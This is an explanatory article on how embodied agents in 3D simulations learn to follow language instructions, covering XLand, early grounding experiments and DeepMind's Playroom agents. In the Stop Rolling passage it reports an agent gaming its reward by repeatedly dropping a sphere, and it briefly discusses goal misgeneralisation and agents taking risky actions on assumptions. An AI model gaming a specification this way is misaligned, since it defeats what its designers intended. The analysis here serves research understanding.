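# Following instructions in simulated 3D worlds: can language be added to an agent that learned by acting?

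## What is missing when an agent has learned to act but knows no human language?

Embodied agents are programs that perceive a world from inside it and act there through a body. The world is often a simulation, such as a house or a video game, where the body is an avatar that can walk, look around and pick things up. Some of these agents also follow instructions in ordinary language. For example, a person types "bring me the red cup" and the avatar looks for it.

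Many embodied agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in a simulator, which returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions followed by more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that turns the agent's observations, and any instruction, into actions. To follow instructions in words, the agent also needs grounding, a learned link between words and the things, properties and actions they refer to in its world. For example, an agent that has grounded the word "cushion" can go to a cushion when told to.

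Suppose an agent learned everything it can do from reward, without any language, and someone then teaches it English. Would it be as easy to direct and correct as a system built on a language model, which learned to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing? This is a question about goal specification, which means conveying to an agent what it should bring about and what it should leave alone.

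There is little direct evidence about agents that learn language after learning to act. The best-known instruction followers, DeepMind's agents in a simulated house and its SIMA agents for video games, had language in their training from the start. Using their successes as evidence that language can be added later assumes that the order of learning makes little difference.

At least one company, the London laboratory Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build an agent that learns to act without learning human language. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account by Huang and Lin, describes a system that learns from its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." NVIDIA, which is developing the training infrastructure with the laboratory, expects that experience to be "quite distinct from human language". Both firms are describing a plan in which they have a stake.

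### The XLand agents

The nearest existing example comes from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021), which introduced XLand, a generator of small 3D arenas with ramps, coloured floors and loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. An agent receives a low-resolution colour image from its avatar's point of view, readings about whatever it is holding, and a goal. It can move, look, grab and use one gadget, which either freezes an object in place or briefly removes an object or player from the arena. A game lasts two minutes and usually includes another player with its own goal.

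The agents learned without recordings of human play. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent of the final generation went through 200 billion training steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which the training software kept choosing so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. For the tests the researchers held out games and arenas. They even rejected any training game that matched a test game after a swap of object colours. The final agent scored in every computer-generated test game that a human could have solved, and it also played hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never met in training. (Scoring meant satisfying the goal for at least one moment, a low bar. The median test score was 112% of a reference value, but DeepMind computed the reference from its own trained agents and not from people.)

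Two years later, Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. For example, when a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, both might vanish and something else appear. Their agent, AdA, gets several tries at the same task and keeps its memory between them. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved from try to try about as quickly as human players did, though the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Agents can therefore experiment, exploit what they find and cope with unfamiliar tasks without human language.

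### How an XLand agent gets its goal

The building block of a goal is a predicate, a statement about the present state of the arena that is either true or false. XLand has four relations: near, on, see and hold. Each has an exact meaning. Two things are "near" each other, for instance, if they are at most one metre apart. Stooke and colleagues applied the relations to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and five floor colours, and counted 212 distinct predicates. A designer joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. One of their examples comes out like this:

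```
   ( hold(me, purple sphere) AND near(me, yellow sphere) )
OR ( near(me, yellow sphere) AND see(me, opponent)
     AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere) )
```

The reward is computed automatically from the goal. Each predicate is either true or false in the current state. An option is true only if all its predicates are true, and the goal is true if at least one of its options is. The agent earns 1 for each step in which the goal is true and 0 otherwise. Training pushes it to collect as much reward as possible over the 900 steps of a game, with early reward counting for more than late reward. Three options of three predicates each, drawn from a stock of about 200, already give more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

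DeepMind's agents receive their goals as two six-by-six grids of whole numbers, according to the technical paper, although the announcement's phrase "a text description of their goal" could suggest that they read English. One grid identifies the predicates by number, and the other encodes how they combine, with 1 for a predicate that must be true, −1 for one that must be false and 0 for one that plays no part. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a flat grid-world version for other researchers, uses a simpler list of numbers, in which the first identifies the type of goal and the rest identify the objects. These goals are still used in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents on them but withholds the list, so the agent has to work out its task from the objects around it and a single reward at the end.

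An XLand agent therefore has a goal space, a set of internal codes that a designer can use to specify, without words, which outcome it should pursue. It also has something similar to grounding. During training, it had to predict which predicates in its goal were currently true, so the code for a purple sphere is linked to what purple spheres look like, but nothing links that code to the English words.

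### A request that does not fit

Take an everyday request: "tidy the room before the guests arrive". A designer could try to write it for an XLand agent by letting the grey floor stand for the toy corner:

```
on(purple cube, grey floor) AND on(yellow sphere, grey floor)
AND on(black pyramid, grey floor)
```

XLand's goal format can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not", but it has no predicates for dirty, broken, fragile or belonging to somebody. Its reward also depends only on the present state, so it cannot express a deadline such as "before the guests arrive". It creates only a general pressure to hurry. (At the paper's discount rate of 0.99 per step, a moment of success one minute from now is worth about 1% of a moment of success now.) The format also cannot express "Put the chairs back where they were", which compares the present with the past, or convey "quietly" or the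 reason for a request.

An agent that receives its goal only as a formula can satisfy the formula without doing what its designers intended. In Stop Rolling, one of the hand-made tests, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the red floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward during each brief fall. This satisfied the goal as written, but the designers' intention was in the task's name, which the agent did not receive. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, which is closer to what the name suggests.

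### Five benefits for specifying goals

Jan Leike, then leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that language models had been good news for alignment because they understand natural language and "know so much about humans". We can break that claim into five benefits for specifying what an agent should do: wide vocabulary, new combinations, unstated defaults, dialogue and correction, and readable reasoning. An agent could have some of these without the others.

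The obvious gap is a wide vocabulary. A language model's training text uses "tidy", "room" and "guests" in many contexts, and the model can list what tidying a living room for visitors usually involves. The XLand agent has 212 predicates, which do not cover everything in its own arena. It can pick up slabs, but no predicate mentions them, so a designer could not ask it to fetch one. Yet the agent used a slab in a test where it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading there. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. It is hard to tell whether this was planning or luck, and DeepMind itself says that such behaviour often looks accidental.

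People also put familiar words together in new ways. "Tidy the room before the guests arrive, but leave the jigsaw out and put the wet coats in the bath" is probably a new sentence, and a language model can work out what it asks for from its parts. Handling a new combination correctly when each part was learned in other combinations is called compositional generalisation. The XLand agent has some of this ability, since it coped with held-out games that were new arrangements of known predicates. But it cannot combine anything from outside that set, which does not include a jigsaw.

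For tidying, the most important benefit of knowing language seems to be that it supplies unstated defaults. People who ask for a room to be tidied don't add "and don't throw away the post, or push everything into the oven". A model trained on a lot of writing about households has a fair chance of filling this in. The XLand agent's reward depends only on what its goal mentions, so it loses no reward if it scatters the other objects on its way to the toy corner. The designer could not simply list everything that should stay put in the test games, because the arenas contained twelve objects and an option had room for only three conditions.

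Language models fill in what an instruction leaves out with default assumptions, which are not always right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that natural language is a richer way to state goals than hand-built formulas, but that users still leave much unsaid, above all about what should not change. It cites tests by Ruan and colleagues in which agents built on language models filled such gaps with unwarranted assumptions and took risky actions.

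Dialogue and correction help when an agent's defaults don't settle what it should do. An agent with language can ask whether the pile of papers is rubbish, and its owner can say "not the cupboard, the box under the stairs". An XLand agent cannot ask anything, although its designer can redirect it. In 500 simple single-condition tasks, Stooke and colleagues swapped the goal partway through, which had never happened in training, and the agent then did almost as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal. An agent without language can therefore be corrected in this way, but only by someone who can write down the right goal as a code, which a person who says "not like that" usually can't do.

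Demonstration is the other option that needs no words. Bauer and colleagues let a specially trained teacher agent control the avatar during AdA's first try, then handed control back. AdA did better afterwards than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the teacher. In early trials, human demonstrations worked remarkably well on some tasks, but on others they could not make up for gaps in AdA's training. Demonstration is also limited because watching somebody tidy the living room once does not show whether the cushions went on the sofa because they belong there or because the sofa was closest.

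Readable reasoning, finally, lets a person check the plan before the agent acts. A language model can write that it will clear the sofa and then bin the newspapers, and the owner can object to the second step. Whether the written steps actually drive the behaviour is a separate problem. The XLand agent writes no plan, so the researchers recorded 30,000 episodes, fitted maps to the activity inside the network and checked which facts they could recover from the maps. They could tell quite reliably whether the agent was in a rewarding state. They found no trace of the full set of conditions in its goal, including those in options it was not currently pursuing. In the living room, such a probe might show that the agent treats the job as finished without explaining why it put the newspapers in the fireplace.

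The value of the five benefits is disputed. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argued that designers can also misspecify a system that only produces text, through the training data or the training process, and that the resulting system may deceive or manipulate.

### Understanding, ability and disposition

Much of the confusion about language and goals comes from failing to distinguish understanding, ability and disposition. An agent understands "tidy the room before the guests arrive" if it connects the words to the right outcome. It has the ability if it can bring that outcome about, and the disposition if it tries to do so when asked.

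A chatbot with no body may understand a request to tidy up but be unable to move anything, while an XLand agent could plausibly carry every toy to the corner without knowing what "tidy" means. An agent can also fail at a familiar goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. In one hand-made test, the agent had to get near an object on the far side of a chasm. Getting near things was among the most common goals it knew, but it fell in and could not get out. The training arenas had no inescapable pits, and the researchers suspect that the agent had learned to behave as though it could not get trapped.

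Better communication does not settle what an agent is disposed to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal allows readings that nobody intended, from goal misgeneralisation, where the trained system may pursue something else even if the goal is stated perfectly. If an agent learned tidying in a thousand simulated rooms where a tidy room always had a clear floor, it may have learned only to clear floors. Given English afterwards, it might describe a tidy room flawlessly, then pile the toys on the stove. Wide vocabulary, new combinations and unstated defaults mostly improve understanding. Dialogue and readable reasoning could help the owner notice the stove in time, but the agent's policy would still be to clear floors.

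An agent's success rate on spoken or typed instructions depends on its understanding, ability and disposition. If an agent told to tidy a room leaves toys on the floor, we can't tell from the score which of the three failed. This is easier to check in an agent that learned to act before it learned language than in one trained with language from the start, because its designers could give it the same goal once as a code and once as a sentence. If it succeeded with the code but failed with the sentence, the fault would be in understanding, since the body and the task are the same in both runs. If it failed with both, that would suggest a problem with ability or disposition. To tell those two apart, designers would have to build rooms where clearing the floor is different from tidying the room, and see which one the agent tries to do.

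## How does an agent learn from reward what words refer to?

The most direct way to teach the meanings of words to an agent that knows none is to put it in a simulated room, give it an instruction and reward it for obeying. Researchers worked this way mainly between 2017 and 2020. DeepMind's later instruction followers learned mostly by imitating people, and the newest ones build on pretrained language models. The early experiments are still useful because their agents started untrained, so we can see how much of the learning concerned words and how much concerned seeing and moving.

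### One word and two objects

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a room with two objects, both the same distance away. The agent received a one-word instruction, such as "pencil" or "striped", that fitted only one of them. It got a reward of 1 for selecting the right object and −1 for selecting the wrong one. If it had selected nothing after 300 steps, a new episode began. The vocabulary had 59 words for shapes, colours, surface patterns, relative sizes ("larger") and relative shades ("darker"). An agent that picked at random would be right half the time, so its average reward would be zero.

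*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same team, used a simple version of the network. One part turns a small colour image into a list of numbers, and a lookup table supplies another list for the word. The network mixes the two lists and passes the result to a memory that carries information from one step to the next. From this memory, it computes a probability for each of eight movements and an estimate of the reward still to come. The learning algorithm makes the actions in an episode more likely if they bring more reward than estimated, and less likely if they bring less.

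The same updates adjust both the numbers stored for each word and the part of the agent that processes images. At the start, the word "pencil" is as arbitrary as the number of a predicate in XLand. It becomes linked to pencils because an agent that walks to pencils when it receives that word earns more reward.

### When reward alone was not enough

In the first design by Hermann and colleagues, an agent that relied on reward alone showed no learning even after millions of episodes. It received a reward only when it selected an object, and it couldn't tell from that single number whether the object's shape, its colour or the wall behind it had mattered. It also received a new image at every step but learned almost nothing from these images.

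The researchers therefore added four auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions whose errors also train the shared parts of the network. The network predicted the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and predicted the words of the instruction from what was in view. It also predicted rewards from stored experience and re-estimated how much reward would follow. The agent learned fastest with all four tasks.

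Hill and colleagues explain that predicting rewards helps the agent learn what words refer to. The training software stores the last four observations of each episode, and the network must predict from the images and the word whether the reward was positive, negative or zero. The last images usually show the object the agent is about to bump into, so this task in effect trains the network to recognise whether the word fits what is in view. This training can be repeated many times without the agent having to cross the room again.

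Because the agent had learned to guess the instruction from the image, it could also output the words that best fitted its current view, which gave the researchers some idea of what it recognised. This is a very limited form of readable reasoning, since the words describe what is in front of the agent and not what it is going to do.

Auxiliary tasks are probably not essential for learning words. The agent in the follow-up learned from reward alone, in a small room with a vocabulary of 56 words, a limit of 100 steps and rewards of 10 and −10. It learned slowly at first and then much faster, and reward prediction only sped this up. The extra predictions seem to be a remedy for scarce feedback, which matters more in some set-ups than in others. (Both papers plot the best five of 16 training runs, so a typical run would look worse.)

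### Learning to see before learning words

The agent started slowly partly because it first had to learn that objects differ from walls and floors, and how to look and move in the same direction. These skills have little to do with language. To measure their effect, Hermann and colleagues taught the same 20 shape words, including "banana" and "zebra", to three groups of agents. Agents that had already learned "ball" and "tv" learned the new words notably faster than agents that started from scratch, and agents that had already learned 20 other shape words were faster still.

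This is mildly encouraging for adding language late, because an agent that can already see and move would have less left to learn. But the two-word agents had also learned that the instruction determines which object brings reward, which an agent trained without language would not know. The experiment had no such agent, so we can't tell how much of the head start came from being able to see and move and how much came from having learned to use the instruction.

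The order of lessons also mattered. Hill and colleagues trained one agent on 40 shape words at once and another on two words, then five, then ten, then all 40. The second agent mastered the full set sooner. It moved to the next set only when it averaged 9.8 out of a possible 10 over 1,000 trials, or about 99% correct choices.

On harder tasks, agents sometimes learned only with a curriculum like this. Hermann and colleagues needed four lessons to teach an agent to fetch an object from a particular room, and only agents that had solved one lesson could solve the next. They also trained agents on three kinds of instruction, such as "pick the red object next to the blue object" and "pick the red in the blue room". Agents starting from scratch learned all three in a single room where patches of floor colour stood in for rooms, but failed in a layout with two rooms and a corridor. An agent trained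 in the single room first did eventually learn the larger layout.

### When the reward fits two meanings

Reward can also leave the meaning of a word open. Hill and colleagues taught agents nonsense words, including "dax", which always referred to a black pencil. The agents never saw black things or pencils in any other context, so "dax" could have meant "pencil" or "black", and both readings earned the same reward. The researchers then offered the agents a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork.

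Agents that had otherwise learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour. So did agents that had learned eight of each, perhaps because colour is directly present in the pixels, while the agent has to work out shape. Only agents trained on 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred the pencil. You could not tell from an agent's training score which meaning it had learned.

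### Using the instruction as a filter

A network also needs a way for the words to affect how it processes the image. The simplest is concatenation, which joins the numbers from the image and the instruction into one long list, so that later layers have to learn how they interact. *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017) compared concatenation with a design in which the instruction acts as a filter on the image.

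Their agent processes each image into 64 feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. One map might respond to green things and another to pillars. From the instruction, the network computes 64 gates, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies every map by its gate:

```
gates          = sigmoid( W × instruction + b )
filtered map i = gate i × feature map i
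```

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights W and b. For "go to the green pillar", a well-trained network would keep the maps for green and for pillars and multiply most of the others by numbers close to zero. Nobody assigns these roles in advance. When the researchers inspected a trained network, they found that gate 36 corresponded to pillars and gate 8 to skull-shaped keys. The word "object" had no gate, which makes sense because it doesn't refer to a particular kind of thing.

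They tested both designs in a world based on the video game Doom. The agent had to reach one of five objects within 30 steps, following instructions such as "go to the short green torch". In the easy mode, both designs succeeded every time on instructions from training, with all the objects in a row in front of the agent. In the hard mode, the agent and the objects started in random places, and the agent often had to search. The gated agent succeeded in 83% of these episodes and the concatenating one in 24%, close to the 20% expected from walking to an object at random. Hill and colleagues' agent had used concatenation successfully, but in a room with only two objects, both at the far end.

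Chaplot and colleagues also trained gated agents to copy a program that always had the target's location. In the hard mode, these agents reached the target in at most 36% of episodes. The program turned straight towards the target even when it was out of view, so it never demonstrated how to search, which the agents that learned from reward had to work out for themselves.

### Learning what counts as success

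All these agents depended on code that checked whether they had obeyed. This is easy to write for "pencil", because the simulator has a record of which object is the pencil. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give a harder example, "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, with blue blocks lying around it, and the code has to accept every such arrangement and nothing else. Even "above" requires a decision. Is a block in the top right corner above one in the bottom left? (The researchers decided, arbitrarily, that only the square immediately above counts.)

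Someone has to settle questions like these for every new kind of sentence. For unrestricted English, the checking code would have to understand English, which is the problem the training was meant to solve. XLand's designers avoided this by restricting goals to predicates they could define exactly.

Bahdanau, Leike and colleagues replaced the code with a reward model, a second neural network that takes an instruction and an image of the world and estimates the probability that the image shows the instruction fulfilled. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where the estimate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The reward model learns from examples of success, which are instructions paired with images of finished results, and examples of failure, which are the situations the agent produces while trying to follow instructions.

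This creates a problem once the agent gets good, because many of the supposed failures are then successes. The reward model learns to reject correct results, and the agent gets worse. To fix this, the researchers discarded the 75% of the agent's results that the reward model rated highest and used only the rest as examples of failure. When they discarded fewer, performance started to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

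The experiments used a five-by-five grid where the agent moves coloured shapes, and 990 instructions written in a formal notation, such as one for putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes with the learned reward, compared with 99.9% for an agent that had a programmed reward and a reward-prediction task. But the learned reward needed many examples. The agent succeeded in about 60% of episodes with 8,000 examples, and the best result took about 130,000, or roughly 130 per instruction.

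For a second set of tasks, the researchers wrote no reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake", and people checked the results of 200 episodes. It succeeded in 58% of them. Its success rate was 92% with four blocks but only 24% with eight, when half the blocks were the wrong colour and often got in the way. A program generated the 100,000 example images for these tasks. The researchers suggest that people could label images instead, but did not test this.

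A separate reward model also helps to distinguish understanding an instruction from being able to carry it out. After training, the researchers made all red squares immovable. Success on instructions that involved a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although the reward model was unchanged and most of these instructions were still possible. The agent had lost some of its ability to carry them out. It then trained further with the same reward model, without any new examples of what the instructions meant, and success rose to 69.3%.

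The reward model judges one image at a time, so its reward, like XLand's, depends only on the present state.

### A new name after one exposure

A person might hold up an unfamiliar kitchen gadget, name it and ask for it a minute later. An agent that needs thousands of examples per word could not follow that request. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for this situation. Each episode placed the agent in a room with three objects, drawn from a set of 30. In the first phase, the agent explored, and when it looked directly at an object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The simulator then moved everything around and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned a reward of 1 for lifting the right object and 0.1 for visiting each object in the first phase. The simulator reassigned the nonsense names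 in every episode, so the agent could not rely on names memorised from earlier ones.

At every step, the agent saved its current view in memory and labelled it with the current words. When the instruction mentioned a dax, the agent could retrieve the views whose labels were most similar to the instruction. It then had to find an object that looked like the one in those views.

After a billion training steps, this agent picked the right object 98% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. It stayed at chance without an auxiliary task, in which the network had to reconstruct the image and words it had just received. The paired memory was less essential, since a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, also reached 98%. But when the researchers limited the transformer's memory to 100 steps, its average fell to 73%, while the paired memory stayed at 98%.

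The agent applied the skill almost perfectly to objects it had never seen, provided it had trained on at least 20 different ones. But its accuracy fell to about 70% with five objects in the room and about 50% with eight, although training with more objects reduced the problem. When the agent learned a name from one object and had to pick up a different object of the same kind, it was right about 55% of the time. Training on that task raised this to 88%. In a second simulated world, where the agent chose between two objects, it averaged 80% on familiar objects and 65% on new ones, with large differences between training runs.

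The agent needed a billion steps of practice at learning names before it could learn a new one from a single sentence, and it had learned "pick up" the slow way. It also forgot each new name when the episode ended. Hill and colleagues suggest that an agent could later train on its stored pairs of words and views to remember new names permanently, but they leave this for future work.

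## How did DeepMind's agents in a simulated house learn from people?

The word-learning agents practised on instructions for which a program could check whether they had succeeded. Nobody can write such a check for every request a person might make in a room full of toys. Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind therefore built agents that learned from people, first by copying recordings of human play and later also from human judgements of their behaviour.

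The work began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Playroom, a simulated L-shaped room with furniture and small objects such as mugs, rubber ducks and toy helicopters. The simulator changes the room's size, contents and colours for every episode. The agent receives a small image from its avatar's point of view and has much the same controls as a human player, with mouse movements to look around, keys to walk and a button to grab. It can also type words.

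### Why the team did not start with human feedback

The team argued that having people give instructions and tell the agent whether it succeeded is nearly useless when the agent is untrained. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 trials, a person has to watch about 1,000 trials to see one success. At two minutes per trial, the limit in the Playroom, that takes about 33 hours.

Information theory makes the point more exactly. A verdict cannot reveal more about the agent's behaviour than its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the verdict is. If p is the success rate, then:

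```
H(p) = − p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

p = 0.5      H = 1 bit
p = 0.001    H ≈ 0.011 bits
```

Judging whether an agent succeeded can therefore provide almost 90 times as much information when the agent succeeds half the time. People could also say which of two failures was better, but the team expected little noticeable difference between failures early in training.

A further problem is that an untrained agent rarely gets into the situations where it most needs feedback. The team cites a standard result, the performance difference lemma:

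```
expert's value − agent's value
   = Σ_s d(s) × Σ_a [ expert(a|s) − agent(a|s) ] × Q(s, a)
```

Value means expected total reward, and d(s) is how often the expert is in situation s. The square brackets contain the difference between the expert's and the agent's probability of choosing action a in that situation, and Q(s, a) is the value the agent would get after taking it. Only situations the expert visits count. For "put the robot on the bed", one such situation is standing beside the bed holding the robot. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it cannot learn from feedback what to do next.

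If the agent chooses every action as often as the expert does, all the brackets in the formula are zero and the gap disappears. The team therefore decided to train the agent to imitate people first, and to collect feedback once it was doing roughly sensible things.

This argument applies to agents that cannot yet do anything. An agent that had already learned to act without language might start from a better position. Suppose it picked up a random object whenever it received a sentence. In a room with eight small objects, it would obey "lift the duck" about one time in eight by chance, which is often enough for feedback to be informative. It would succeed much less often at "put the duck under the chair by the window". The team did not test such an agent.

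### Setters and solvers

The team hired contractors to play in pairs so that the agents would have behaviour to imitate. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, carried it out. The setter ended the episode when satisfied, or when the solver had clearly failed. There were 24 prompts and up to ten additions, such as a request to refer to objects by colour. With these prompts, basic skills like lifting, counting and arranging came up often enough, but the setters chose the task and the words.

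This produced 610,608 episodes, about two years of play, with 320,144 different setter utterances. The team describes these as unique tasks, though many are probably different wordings of the same task. The agents had a vocabulary of about 550 words, largely the most common ones in the recordings, plus a single marker that stood for every other word.

Using people also meant that nobody had to define success in advance. In one episode, a setter who was looking at a red toy plane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the episode counted as a success.

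### How the agent learned from the recordings

Most of the training was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the actions people took. At each step of a recording, the network receives what the human solver saw and read, and assigns a probability to every possible action. Training reduces this loss:

```
loss = − Σ over steps  ln P( human's action | everything seen and read so far )
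```

The agent does not act during this training, so it doesn't matter that it would fail at first. But once it acts for itself, a small mistake can take it somewhere no human player went, such as a corner behind the wardrobe. It has no example to follow there, so it makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the resulting loss of performance grows with the square of the episode's length.

Cloning also provided little training in language, because only about one step in 2,000 contained an utterance to imitate. The team added two auxiliary tasks to help the network connect words with images. In the first, language matching, the network received an image and an instruction and had to predict whether they came from the same episode. Someone told to lift a red robot usually ends up with one in the middle of the screen, so learning what "red" and "robot" refer to helps the network with this task.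 In the second, the network had to predict whether an object such as a yellow duck was in view. The simulator supplied the right answers, although people could have labelled images instead.

The agent also practised in the Playroom and earned reward for behaving like a person. The reward came from a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The discriminator took the instruction and about one second of images and estimated the probability D that a human was playing. The agent's reward at each step was −ln(1 − D), which is about 0.1 when D is 0.1 and about 2.3 when D is 0.9. This practice can teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes, because it earns more reward when it returns to situations that resemble human play.

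The reward depended on the instruction as well as the movements. In one recording, the agent earned reward for finding a white robot and putting it on the bed. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that matched no robot in the room, the same behaviour earned little. But the discriminator was trained to recognise human behaviour rather than whether the task succeeded. The people in the recordings were sometimes clumsy or inattentive, and an agent that imitates them perfectly will be too.

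The agent needed instructions to practise on. The same network learned both to give and to follow instructions, so one copy could act as the instruction-giver, or setter, for another. Early in training, the setter copy often gave impossible instructions. In half of the practice episodes, the simulator therefore rebuilt the room from a recorded session and replayed the human setter's movements and words, which the team called setter replay.

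### Which parts of the training mattered

The team first compared the methods on a single task, putting a named object on the bed, for which it had 40,498 recordings of people succeeding. An agent that had only the discriminator's reward and language matching never improved on its random starting point. This fits the argument about feedback, although here the feedback came from a network and took no human time. An agent trained only by cloning learned to carry objects to the bed but not to understand the instruction, since it apparently chose the objects at random. Adding either the auxiliary tasks or the discriminator to cloning gave much better results, and adding both gave the best.

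The same order appeared with the full set of recordings. Human raters watched videos of agents responding to replayed setters and decided whether each had done what the setter asked:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning, without instructions | under 5% |
| Cloning, without images | about 2% |
| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning and auxiliary tasks | 37% |
| Cloning, auxiliary tasks and discriminator | 47% |
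| All of these and setter replay | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

The first row is a no-language baseline, the same agent trained and tested without instructions. It shows how often an agent would satisfy the setter by doing what people usually do in such rooms. This was rare in the Playroom, so the better agents must have been using the instructions.

The best agent did about as well with live setters, succeeding 59% of the time. The researchers also found that every doubling of the data improved the scores by a similar amount, and that practice on one kind of instruction helped with others. With an eighth of the recordings about placing objects and nothing else, an agent reached 7% of the performance it had with all the data. When it also trained on every other kind of instruction, it reached 60%. (The agents also coped with orange ducks, a combination the researchers had removed from training.)

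### MIA and the Playhouse

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) described the team's next agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent). Its world, the Playhouse, had several rooms, including a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each. The recordings contained 2.94 years of play and 778,808 unique instructions. Some setters had no prompt and made up requests like "Bring food to the table so that we can eat".

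MIA's training was simpler than its predecessor's. The team dropped the discriminator, the practice in the simulator and the task that relied on the simulator's knowledge of which objects were in view. They kept cloning and language matching, which they now called a contrastive loss because it contrasts genuine pairs of image and instruction with false ones:

```
loss = − ln D(image, its own instruction)
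       − ln( 1 − D(image, another episode's instruction) )
```

D is the probability that the network assigns to a pair being genuine. If the network cannot tell the genuine pair from the false one and outputs 0.5 for both, the loss is about 1.39. If it outputs 0.9 for the genuine pair and 0.2 for the false one, the loss falls to about 0.33. Shuffling the instructions among episodes produces the false pairs, so nobody has to label them. The extra computation slowed training by less than 1%. MIA did worse when the researchers removed this loss. It also did worse when they made it choose one small movement at a time instead of eight.

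According to the abstract, MIA succeeds 75% of the time with non-adversarial people, meaning people who were not trying to make it fail. The results section gives a success rate of over 70%, which was 75% of the rate human solvers achieved, so the abstract's 75% is probably relative to human performance. MIA was best at going to places and lifting things, and worse at counting and at placing objects in relation to each other.

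The team also reports that MIA tidied rooms and asked clarifying questions, although no researcher had told it to. It presumably learned both from the human solvers. If so, an agent can learn some unstated defaults without reading about households, since people who tidy a simulated room show where they think things belong. But it can learn only the defaults that come up in the recordings this way.

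MIA could not follow instructions containing a noun or verb it had not been trained on. To see how much teaching it needed, the researchers recorded people playing with a new object, a drum, and trained MIA further on a mix of these recordings and the old data. Less than 12 hours of new recordings were enough for MIA to reach its best performance at lifting drums and naming their colour. To teach a new verb, "to clear", people demonstrated removing everything from a table or shelf. MIA could not do this at first, but after training with about an hour of demonstrations, it scored close to the maximum possible.

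These figures are encouraging for teaching words to an agent that can already act, especially compared with the long training that the first word-learning agents needed. They measure how long people had to play, though, and not how long the network had to train. Like the agents that learned "ball" and "tv" first, MIA also already knew how to use an instruction, so an agent with no language might need much longer than an hour to learn "clear". (Demonstrations are also not the only option, since researchers have relabelled existing Playroom recordings with a pretrained model.)

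### Why predicting human actions was a poor test

How well a network predicts human actions in held-out recordings can be measured without raters, but it was a misleading measure of progress. In 2020, the agents trained with the discriminator followed instructions better than the others but predicted human actions worse. When the researchers stopped training MIA at its best prediction score, people always rated the resulting agents lower than agents that had trained for longer.

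*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) suggests this is because the prediction score gives every step the same weight, although most steps hardly matter. In the Playhouse recordings, players were idle about 69% of the time, while a task may depend on a single grasp.

Imagine an episode of 1,000 steps, with 700 idle steps and one grasp. Agent A assigns a probability of 0.95 to each idle step and 0.9 to the grasp. Agent B assigns 0.96 to each idle step but only 0.01 to the grasp, so it will almost certainly not pick up the object. If they are equal on all other steps, their scores differ as follows:

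```
B's gain on idle steps:   700 × ln(0.96 / 0.95)  ≈ 7.3
B's loss on the grasp:      1 × ln(0.90 / 0.01)  ≈ 4.5
```

Agent B gets the better score and fails the task.

The team compared how various tests ranked their agents with how live human evaluation ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.46 for action prediction and 0.64 for scripted tasks, in which a program gives the instruction and checks the result. Scripted tasks could reject correct behaviour, such as answering "cyan" when the program's expected answer was "blue".

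Live evaluation was slow, and people gave slightly easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were. The team therefore built the Standardised Test Suite from 160 recorded situations. The simulator replays a human episode up to a chosen moment, usually around the time of the instruction, and then the agent takes over. Each agent gets ten attempts at each situation, and raters watch the videos and mark success or failure. The suite took less than a sixth as much human time as live evaluation and had a rank correlation of 0.81 with it. It cannot test real dialogue, because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over.

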